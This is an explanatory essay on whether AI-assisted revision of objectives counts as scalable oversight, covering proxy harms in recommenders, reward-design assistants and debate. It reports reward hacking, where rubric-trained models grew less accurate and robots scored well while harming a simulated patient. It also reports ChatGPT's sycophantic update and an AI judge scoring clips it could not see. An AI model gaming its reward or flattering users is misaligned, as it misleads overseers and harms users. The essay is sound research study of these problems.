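# Is AI-assisted revision of objectives a special case of scalable oversight?

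## Objectives, outputs and the two ways of correcting an AI system

Developers give an AI system an objective, which is a formula, a score or a set of written instructions that stands in for what they want. An objective almost always covers only some of what the developers care about, in which case researchers call it a proxy. A system that pursues a proxy hard enough tends to damage whatever the proxy leaves out. People can correct such a system by judging its outputs, one answer or action at a time, or by revising the objective itself, and AI assistants can help with either job. Scalable oversight is the research field that studies how to help people judge outputs, and it has established methods, theorems and experiments. There is far less research on helping people revise objectives, or assisted revision. Researchers could treat assisted revision as a case of scalable oversight and borrow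 its results, but whether this is legitimate depends on how the two problems relate.

### Four forms of objective

A recommender system can illustrate all the common forms. *Bridging Systems* (2023) defines it as an algorithm that selects which items from a large pool to show a user. The Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage are examples. Most social media recommenders optimize for engagement, meaning they pick the posts most likely to draw clicks, likes, comments or shares.

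The simplest objective is a reward function that engineers write by hand. In 2023, Twitter published part of its ranking code, along with a file listing the weights. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* recounts that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author for 75. A post's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the predicted probability that the user will take that action. The documentation site Mintlify gives the same kind of formula for the newer code of X, formerly Twitter, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people set the weights based on what they decide the feed is for.

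Many goals are hard to express as a formula. Nobody knows the right weight for "time well spent", for example, but most people can look at two feeds and say which they would rather have had. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons of this kind. People choose the better of two outputs, and developers then fit a neural network that predicts these choices and derive a score from it, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes as common practice. The resulting reward model can score outputs that no person has seen, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for ChatGPT, the language model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated using reward signals, and the model is updated to make responses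 like the highly rated ones more likely.

A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria for quality. A second AI model (the verifier) marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the share of the total weight that the output earns. Suppose a rubric for news feeds gives 3 points for showing two viewpoints on a contested story and 5 for including no posts that fact-checkers have flagged. A feed that meets both criteria scores 8 out of 8, while one that shows both viewpoints but includes a flagged post scores 3 out of 8. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring rule, with a separate rubric for every prompt.

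Written principles are broader. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write one set of principles for all tasks, and an AI model uses them to give feedback on outputs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment. A principle for a feed might be "prefer posts that the user would still be glad tomorrow to have seen."

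Developers often combine these forms, but they differ in how easily a person can revise them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) contrasts principles that people can inspect and edit with an opaque learned score. An engineer can delete an unwanted line from a rubric, but changing a reward model means collecting new comparisons and training it again. Editing a rubric is quick, though a system trained on the old rubric must still be retrained on the new one.

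### Why an incomplete objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designers care about four features of the world, which the paper calls attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers write an objective that includes only revenue and engagement quality. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so an algorithm that seeks ever more revenue and engagement must take room from something else, and it can take that room from diversity and well-being without lowering its score.

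In the example, the designers' utility is the sum of the four attributes, and scarce resources limit the sum of the attributes' squares to 100. Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so utility is 16. As the algorithm shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the feed may pass through a point where all four attributes are at 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. The algorithm continues past this point because its own score is still rising. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7 each and the other two at zero. Utility is then about 14, lower than at the start, although the score has risen throughout, from 2 to about 14.

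An incomplete objective may therefore work well at first, and test well during that time, but cause damage as optimization continues. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the general point that optimizing for a proxy can break the correlation that made it useful, especially as the optimization grows more powerful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a formal model with the exact conditions under which this damage occurs.

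Real feeds behave roughly like the example. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Users rated that feed slightly higher overall but valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, so engagement was a fair proxy for what they wanted in general but a poor one for politics. A later study of X found that the feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with users' self-reported values. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* links this to replies, which the algorithm weights far more heavily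 than likes even though they make up under seven percent of interactions.

Audits of a company's feed can only examine the algorithm already in use. William Brady and colleagues instead built their own for an experiment summarized in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to different rankings for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. It did not significantly change what users posted, liked or shared, so the evidence of harm concerns what they saw and how hostile they thought their network was.

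Making the objective more detailed does not remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions, with detailed rubrics as the objective and a strong verifier to apply them. They then asked three leading AI models to compare its answers from before and after the training. When these judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The verifier could apply the rubrics, but the rubrics were incomplete. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9 percent concerned errors or content that should be absent. Listing what a good answer includes is easier than listing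 every way it might mislead. The judges were AI models too and may share blind spots, but the reversal is too large to attribute to careless grading.

### Judging an output and changing the objective

An output judgment is a person's verdict on one answer, action or outcome. A moderator makes one by removing a post from a feed, and a user makes one by pressing the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply. Each verdict takes time and expertise, so the total effort grows with the number of outputs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two situations where this stops working: when the system acts faster than a person can review, and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. A verdict also usually affects little beyond the output being judged. Removing one inflammatory post doesn't change the ranking formula, which will promote the next one.

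In RLHF, a judgment about an output affects more than that output, because it becomes one of the many data points that shape the reward model, and so helps form an objective. This overlap is a large part of why it is hard to say how judging outputs relates to revising objectives. Still, a person who compares two outputs decides only which is better. They do not decide what the reward model should reward, and may never learn what it came to reward.

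Objective revision means replacing or amending the objective after seeing or predicting what optimizing it does. It affects every later output, including those nobody will look at. In the Bluesky experiment, a redesigned ranking gave less room to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive dialogue. This change reduced toxic content throughout the feeds of the users assigned to it, and after the election they reported enjoying the platform more than users of the engagement feed did.

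A mistaken revision of an objective affects as many outputs as a good one. A reviser has to work out what the old objective left out and predict what a system will do with the new one. Milli and colleagues tried an obvious revision on their data, re-ranking each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. Anger and partisanship fell, but largely because users were shown fewer tweets from their political opponents, and hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same. Fixing one omission can therefore create another. The re-ranking had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so we can't infer what a platform would get from its full pool.

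In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway. Days later it began a rollback, which took around 24 hours. The testers' unease about the outputs was justified, but sensing that something is off does not show which part of the objective to change.

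An AI assistant can help to close that gap. In a less serious case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company had its coding agent, Codex, compare training outputs that mentioned such creatures with outputs that did not, and found that one reward signal scored the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI removed the signal. This is a small example of assisted revision, because an AI system supplied information about a flaw in the objective and people changed the objective. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and it showed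 the same tendency.

Goblins do no harm, so little is lost if a company notices them only after they appear. Marklund and colleagues observe that developers can typically fix a particular failure of an objective once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their proofs of catastrophic outcomes apply to very capable systems whose objective is fixed at the start. They expect that updating the objective as the system acts would do better, but leave open when it would be enough. The outcome may then depend heavily on how quickly and how well people revise the objective, and so on the quality of the help they get.

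### The question in three versions

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided, together with the methods proposed for it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) puts the stress on training: developers need accurate supervision even when a task is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Other definitions draw the boundary elsewhere. The methods have in common that AI systems help with the evaluation while human judgment remains its foundation:

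- In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides between them, weighing the arguments, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes, rather than the underlying task.
- In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that copies of an AI system answer, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes as a way to turn hard evaluations into problems that people can supervise.
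- In recursive reward modeling, agents trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate the next, more capable agent, so that, in the description of *Confirmation bias* (2025), successively more capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using its protocols in production. Work on revising objectives can therefore draw mostly on the field's theorems and experiments, with little evidence from practice.

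Suppose the team that runs a feed must choose between two new ranking rubrics, and watches two AI systems debate which is better. If assisted revision is a special case of scalable oversight, existing guarantees about debate apply to the team's decision, and existing studies give some idea of how often it will decide well. Otherwise, the debate may still help, but nobody has shown that it does. Guarantees would require new proofs, and estimating success rates would require new experiments. A team that wrongly assumed the existing results applied would be too confident in a decision that affects every user of the feed.

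"Is it a special case?" can be a question about definitions, theorems or evidence. The question about definitions is whether choosing or repairing an objective counts as a task that people cannot easily evaluate. The question about theorems is whether their guarantees apply. A guarantee holds only under its premises, for instance that the question before the judge has a correct answer, and it takes separate work to find out whether "which rubric should the feed follow?" meets them. The question about evidence is whether experiments can test the claim. An experiment that measures how often judges pick the correct answer needs an independent record of the correct answers, and it is unclear what would serve as one for the aims of a news feed. These three questions can have different answers, since a definition may be broad enough to include the team's choice of rubric even if no theorem about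 debate covers it and no experiment has tested anything like it.

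## What a person must get right when revising an objective, and how an AI can help

Whether revising an objective counts as a task that people cannot easily evaluate depends on what the revision requires of them. The recommender example comes from a formal model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows when an incomplete objective does lasting harm, when revision prevents the harm, and what the person revising has to know. In the model, that person needs a great deal of knowledge, some of which an AI assistant could supply. Two researchers have built such an assistant for people who design reward functions for self-driving cars, and tested it with a small group of experts.

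### When an incomplete objective does harm

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility, U, rises with each one. Because resources are scarce, the only possible states of the world are those where a constraint function, C, is zero or less. C also rises with each attribute. In the recommender example, C is the sum of the four squares minus 100. The person cannot change the world directly. Instead, they give a system a proxy that includes only J attributes, fewer than L, because listing everything they care about is impractical. The person knows only that the system will change the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can get.

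If the process settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could increase the score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the process would not be finished. When an attribute's lowest possible value is tolerable, gains elsewhere may justify the loss.

The model's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is intolerable. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy with fewer than L attributes will eventually push the person's utility below any given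 level, however low, regardless of the starting state or the system's algorithm. The first condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy, and a way of optimizing it forever, that keep returning the person to an acceptable level of utility.

The first condition tends to hold when trade-offs that are worthwhile at first become steadily worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with the sensitivity of an attribute, which is how much utility changes when that attribute receives slightly more of the available resources:

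sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The numerator is the utility gained from a little more of attribute i, and the denominator is the resources that increase uses. Given two technical assumptions about the shapes of U and C, the first condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. In the recommender example, each unit of an attribute adds one unit of utility, and the next unit uses twice the attribute's current value in resources, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), which is highest when the attribute is scarce.

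The example is mild because no attribute can fall below zero, so utility stops falling at about 14. Losses can be unlimited only if some attribute can keep getting worse. Community well-being may be like that in reality, since a community can be much worse off than merely not thriving.

Avoiding these problems by writing a better objective at the start may require more detail than a designer can supply. Marklund and colleagues estimate that, under their conditions, a safe fixed objective must contain roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe alternatives the designer must list in case the first ones prove unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also proves that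 any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. The proxy in that proof is contrived, though, and the paper predicts that most natural proxies will do well if they have to match human values closely. These results make revision attractive without showing that it works.

### When revision prevents the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add revision to the model. At regular intervals, the person sees everything that has happened to the world so far and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off.

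Without further assumptions, the best way to guard against the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. The system might slightly increase an attribute the objective includes while destroying a huge amount of one it omits. For example, a feed might eliminate all diversity to gain one extra click. If this can happen in any length of time, however brief, no revision interval is short enough to prevent it.

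A more useful result follows if the system is assumed to be efficient, meaning that it does not waste resources. It may still reduce diversity, but only as much as raising revenue or engagement requires. The person can then choose a proxy that helps, at least for a while. The proxy should include the J attributes that are currently the most sensitive, and value them exactly as the person does when everything else stays the same. Near the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from things the person cares about less to things they care about more. This guarantee holds only near the current state because the gain from a small change grows in proportion to its size, while the error from treating sensitivities as fixed grows with the square of its size and eventually overtakes the gain.

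If the system can't leave this safe neighborhood before the next revision, the person can choose a new proxy each time and improve the world at every step. This protection depends on how far the system can move between revisions, so revising twice as often protects the person as much as making the system half as fast. Marklund and colleagues use a different argument to reach the compatible conclusion that a designer who supplies only a little information about their preferences can still benefit from a system, provided they limit how hard it optimizes.

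The guarantee doesn't cover how much the person gains, and it can stop applying early. Suppose the recommender may mention two of the four attributes, and the four have values of 1, 1, 1 and about 9.8. The three scarce attributes are equally sensitive, so no pair is clearly the most sensitive and the theorem doesn't identify a safe proxy. Utility at this point is about 13, although 20 is possible.

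### A proxy that starts out right and becomes wrong

The table shows how the recommender's feed changes as the algorithm optimizes revenue and engagement quality equally. The starting values and lower limits of zero are illustrative, while the utility function and constraint come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility | Sensitivity of revenue and engagement | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being |
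|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Improving | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Somewhat late | 6.3 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Very late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | unlimited |

At the start, revenue and engagement are seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes, so the designers' proxy is the right one under the theorem. The feed gains about seven units of revenue for each unit of diversity it gives up. By the time the attributes stand at 7, 7, 1 and 1, the ratio has reversed, and the feed gives up about seven units of diversity for each further unit of revenue. The designers wrote the proxy correctly and nobody changed it, but it became wrong because the feed changed the conditions it applied to.

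A team that revises the objective at the best point can switch off the optimization and keep a utility of 20. If the team first looks when the feed has reached 7, 7, 1 and 1, utility has fallen back to 16 and the whole gain is lost. The score has risen from 10 to 14 by then, so anyone watching only the score would think things were going well. If the feed moves along its path at a steady speed, small delays do little harm, but the loss grows much faster than the delay. A team that is half as late loses only about 1 point instead of 4.

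Choosing the right attributes does not make up for being slow. If the very late team correctly switches the proxy to diversity and well-being but waits equally long before looking again, the feed passes back through the best point and returns to 1, 1, 7 and 7. Even if the team picks the most sensitive pair every time, it will find a utility of 16 at every revision. With half the revision interval, it would have found a utility of 20.

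Speed does not make up for choosing the wrong attributes either. If the designers had begun with diversity and well-being, utility would have fallen from the first step, since each unit of diversity gained would have reduced revenue by about seven units. Utility would have ended at 14.1 without ever rising above its starting value. Adjusting the weights of the attributes already in the proxy doesn't improve the final state. The other two attributes go to zero whatever weights a team gives to revenue and engagement, and the equal weights in the table already lead to the best of the possible final states.

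Which attributes belong in the proxy also depends on the system. For a system that can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell advise mentioning the most sensitive attribute together with the least sensitive one, so that resources flow from one to the other. From 1, 1, 7 and 7, a proxy of revenue and diversity takes the feed to 5, 1, 5 and 7, with a utility of 18. A second proxy of engagement and well-being then takes it to 5, 5, 5 and 5. Two revisions reach the best state with no danger of overshooting, although building a system that leaves a large and unknown set of attributes untouched is a hard problem in itself. To write a good proxy, the reviser therefore has to know both what people value and what the system will do with whatever the proxy leaves out.

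### What the model grants, and the parts of a revision

The person in the model has abilities that a real team lacks. They see the value of every attribute at every revision, including attributes that the proxy doesn't mention. A real team might not see community well-being fall from 7 to 1, because it is so hard to measure. The person also knows every sensitivity, and so knows both their trade-offs and the resources that each attribute uses up. They can write a proxy that matches their utility exactly for the attributes it mentions, and thinking takes them no time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limited rationality and disagreements between people to future work, and assume that the system does not interfere with the person's ability to revise.

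Taking these abilities away shows that a person revising an objective has to notice that the system has drifted, find out what now matters most, write a new proxy, and do all of this in time.

A person can't notice drift from the score alone, because the score keeps rising as the drift happens. An assistant could track measures that the objective omits, or search for situations where the system behaves badly. Such a search is more like looking for a counterexample to the objective than grading a sample of outputs. Noticing drift helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about its sycophantic update, but the company launched it anyway.

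To find out what now matters most, the reviser has to compare attributes that may have no common unit. An assistant could show people two feeds that differ mainly in diversity and revenue, ask which they prefer, and repeat this until it can estimate how much of one they would give up for the other. It could also work out the resource side of the trade-off from facts about the system. The values have to come from people, and if the assistant asks about the wrong attributes, their answers won't help the reviser even if they are accurate.

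Writing the proxy means turning those values into something a system can pursue, such as a formula, a rubric or a set of principles, and predicting the effects. An assistant can draft several versions and simulate each one. Milli and colleagues' rule for re-ranking tweets was easy to write, but it was hard to foresee that it would remove tweets by users' political opponents.

An assistant can help a person decide in time by speeding up the parts of a revision other than the decision. It could save more time by making the decision itself, but then it would no longer be assisting a person with the revision. A team that needs longer to think can slow the system down instead, because the guarantee depends only on how far the system moves between revisions.

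### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers have mostly revised reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications that explained how their reward was designed. In all eight cases, the designers wrote the reward as a weighted sum of attributes, then adjusted the weights or attributes until the car learned to drive acceptably. A designer working this way discovers a flaw only when the car happens to meet a situation that exposes it.

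To look for such situations in advance, an assistant needs some idea of what else the designer might have meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers this by treating the written reward as evidence about the true reward, given the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. Her reward therefore doesn't account for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

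Their model assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward that leads to good behavior in the environments where they test it:

P(written reward | true reward, test environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behavior)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing a reward that works well in the test environment. At β = 0 the written reward would carry no information, and at a high β the designer almost always writes one that works well there. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the one that Alice wrote. Since her maps contained no lava, rewards that punish lava severely and rewards that ignore it would have led to the same behavior there. Both remain equally plausible, so the robot has reason to be unsure about lava while staying fairly confident about grass.

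Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this belief with cautious planning, in which the robot picks the path that looks best under the least favorable plausible reward. In simple grid worlds, the robot avoided lava, even in some versions where no input identified it as lava. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had already sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The robot then had to work out which reward on the raw inputs would match the designer's intended behavior, and how uncertain to be about that reward.

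A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unexpected things of value, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that designers' mistakes follow no systematic pattern, but a team that always forgets what is hard to measure makes systematic mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the belief about the true reward to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next.

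### How Assisted Reward Design works

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built an assistant that asks such questions. It shows the designer a new environment in which the current reward might fail, and the designer revises the reward in response. They tested it on a simplified driving task, where a car on a three-lane highway has to merge into the leftmost lane among two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. Each round has four steps:

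1. The designer picks weights that make the car drive well in the environments they have seen so far.
2. The assistant interprets these weights as evidence, as in inverse reward design, and updates its belief about the true weights. It represents the belief as 500 candidate sets of weights, and candidates that explain the designer's choices better become more common.
3. The assistant draws 64 environments at random from a large pool and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's response to each. It proposes the most informative one.
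4. The designer watches how the car drives there under the current reward, and revises the weights.

For the third step, the assistant calculates how much it expects the designer's answer about each environment to reduce its uncertainty about the true weights. Suppose the news feed team used this method and four objectives seemed equally plausible. The assistant would start with two bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no answers would single out one objective. On a quiet news day, all four might produce the same feed, so the team's reaction would teach the assistant nothing. On election day, two might promote furious posts and two might not. The team's reaction would then rule out one pair and leave one bit of uncertainty, so the assistant should show the team election day.

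This procedure finds failures indirectly, because the plausible objectives disagree most in the kinds of situation that the designer has not yet considered, and the current reward is often wrong there. One proposed environment, a fairly empty road with just two other vehicles, looked easy, but the current reward made the car crash.

The designer can revise the weights in joint or independent mode. In joint mode, the new weights must work in every environment so far. In independent mode, they need to work only in the new one, and the assistant combines the answers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared these approaches in a user study, and He and Dragan cite it as evidence that independent design is less of a burden.

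The assistant mainly helps the designer notice the problem before the car is on the road. The designer still has to see that the driving is bad, work out why and find better weights. The assistant's belief about what the designer wants covers only the features already in the reward, so the assistant cannot represent the possibility that the designer cares about something else entirely. If a result looks strange, the designer can add a feature, and the assistant then reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

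### The study with 14 experts

He and Dragan first used simulated designers, whose true reward they knew. In both modes, environments chosen for their information led to better rewards than those chosen at random or by difficulty (how close the other vehicles and cones were to the car).

They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution and ran the study over Zoom. The experts had ten minutes to get to know the features, then designed rewards over four rounds, with the same three ways of choosing the next environment and three random seeds, for a total of 36 reward designs. He and Dragan varied the order of the methods so that practice would not favor any one of them.

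Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan instead counted how often the car broke seven rules in environments that had not been used in the design. The rules covered driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable maneuvers, hitting a vehicle, hitting an object, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The assistant's environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated how the car drove in each proposed environment, and these ratings indicated that the assistant found more revealing failures than the difficulty measure did.

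This evidence is encouraging but early. He and Dragan plot the average violations but don't give the counts in the text, so it's hard to say how large or reliable the advantage was. They compared three ways of choosing the next test, and the results support the claim that a well-chosen test helps more than a random or crowded one. But the experts never worked with tests they chose themselves, as designers normally do. The seven rules are also an incomplete objective. Tailgating breaks none of them, and neither did the driving in some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, such as narrowly missing another car.

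The method would also be hard to use on a larger problem. To propose one environment, the assistant had to plan 32,000 drives, one for each of 500 candidates in each of 64 environments, which took about four minutes even in this simple world. The method also needs a simulator and a pool of environments that resembles the real world, and nobody has an equivalent simulator for how a society responds to a news feed. Nor do He and Dragan guarantee that the method will find the important failures.

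### What has followed

Later researchers have mostly automated or assisted other parts of the revision. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, helped people write the new proxy. They asked 11 practitioners to adjust eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander so that the reward would match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. All 11 could see how their weights scored each clip. Six also saw a number for how well the weights agreed with the expert, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For example, if the weights ranked 12 of 15 pairs as the expert did and reversed the other 3, the number would be (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

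Landers trained on the final rewards from the group with the number reached the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the group without it. The group with the number also found the task less demanding. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The number did little for speed, since participants who had it still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight features were sufficient to describe the goal, so participants never faced the central problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the proxy leaves out something that matters.

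Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated the repair. Their algorithm keeps the reward a person wrote and learns a correction to add to it. It trains a system on the current reward, then gets feedback on whether that system or a simple reference system behaves better. When the feedback contradicts the written reward, the algorithm tends to lower the reward for the worse behavior rather than raise it for the better one. In one test, a written reward for pandemic policy left out the political damage caused by lockdowns, so the system kept strict lockdowns even when infections were low. The method matched or beat the alternatives in all four test environments, usually with fewer comparisons.

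The preferences in these tests came from a simulated person who knew the true reward, so the results don't show how well real people would do. The division of labor also differs from He and Dragan's. A person using this algorithm judges only behavior, and the algorithm turns those judgments into a new objective that the person may never inspect. In the insulin-dosing test, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance, which suggests that a single round of repair may not last.

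Other systems use AI models for most of the loop. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for a racing game from a description of the task, and the system itself scores how well each one agrees with a set of preference labels. *RDA* (2026) formalizes the problem as finding the reward function for which the trained system best follows an instruction. The quality of the outcome then depends on the person or system that scores the behavior.

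*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automated methods on simulated robots. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms instead of changing the reward's structure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, adjusting weights cannot add a missing attribute.

High scores also did not reliably indicate good behavior. Two of the researchers rated videos of the robots. Of 67 trained humanoids, 9 earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see in a video, and on the assistive tasks, ratings of whether a robot completed its task correlated only weakly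 with the benchmark, at 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks. In some clips, the camera angle hid what mattered, but an AI judge scored them anyway. The researchers found the problem when they watched the clips themselves, and they rendered them again.

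## How debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are meant to keep human judgment reliable

The robot clips were short enough to watch, but a viewer could still miss how hard a robot was pressing. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are meant for work that is much harder to check. Each method gives the person a task small enough to do well, and relies on an argument that doing it well should produce the right answer to a much larger question.

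One task can illustrate all three methods. Suppose a news feed showed a user 1,024 posts in a month, and someone wants to know how many contained a false claim. A person can check a post in ten minutes, so checking them all would take about 170 hours. An AI system can answer immediately, but the person can't tell whether the answer is right.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training AI systems on a game:

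1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. A possible instruction is to pick the system that said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The debates are needed only in training, and afterwards a system can state its answer without one. Because human time is limited, a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts can decide most of the training debates.

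In the feed task, one system (the claimant) might answer that 96 posts contained a false claim, and the other (the challenger) might object. The claimant then has to say how many of the 96 were in each half of the month's posts, for example 40 in the first 512 and 56 in the rest. The challenger picks the half whose count it disputes, the claimant splits that half again, and so on. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single post. The judge checks that post and confirms that the claimant's numbers added up in each round. If the total was wrong and the sums were right, at least one half had a wrong count in every round, so the challenger always had an error to point to. If the claimant's counts were all right, there was no error for the challenger to point to.

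The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate between two AI systems follows only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree if both systems choose their statements well. The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues therefore rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question, since the claim may be true in some settings and false in others.

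### Why a short debate can settle a very large question

They also give a mathematical analogy in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. It can therefore answer only a modest range of questions alone, and the analogy shows how much judging a debate extends that range.

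Without help, the program can answer only the questions it can compute itself. If one AI system may offer a solution, the program can also confirm claims of the form "there exists a timetable without clashes", because checking a timetable is much easier than finding one. A second system lets the program test claims such as "there exists a plan that works for every possible objection". The claimant picks the plan, and the challenger then picks the objection. If the claim is true, the claimant has a plan that survives every objection, and if it is false, the challenger can defeat any plan. Each further statement by the systems adds another "there exists" or "for every" to the claims the program can test.

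| Statements in the debate | Form of the claim | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program checks the question directly | P |
| One | There exists an x that passes the check | NP |
| Two | There exists an x such that, for every y, the pair passes the check | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | There exists an x such that, for every y, there exists a z, and so on | PSPACE |

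PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. A standard theorem of complexity theory shows that any such problem can be rewritten as an alternating claim of the kind in the last row. Irving and colleagues conclude that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

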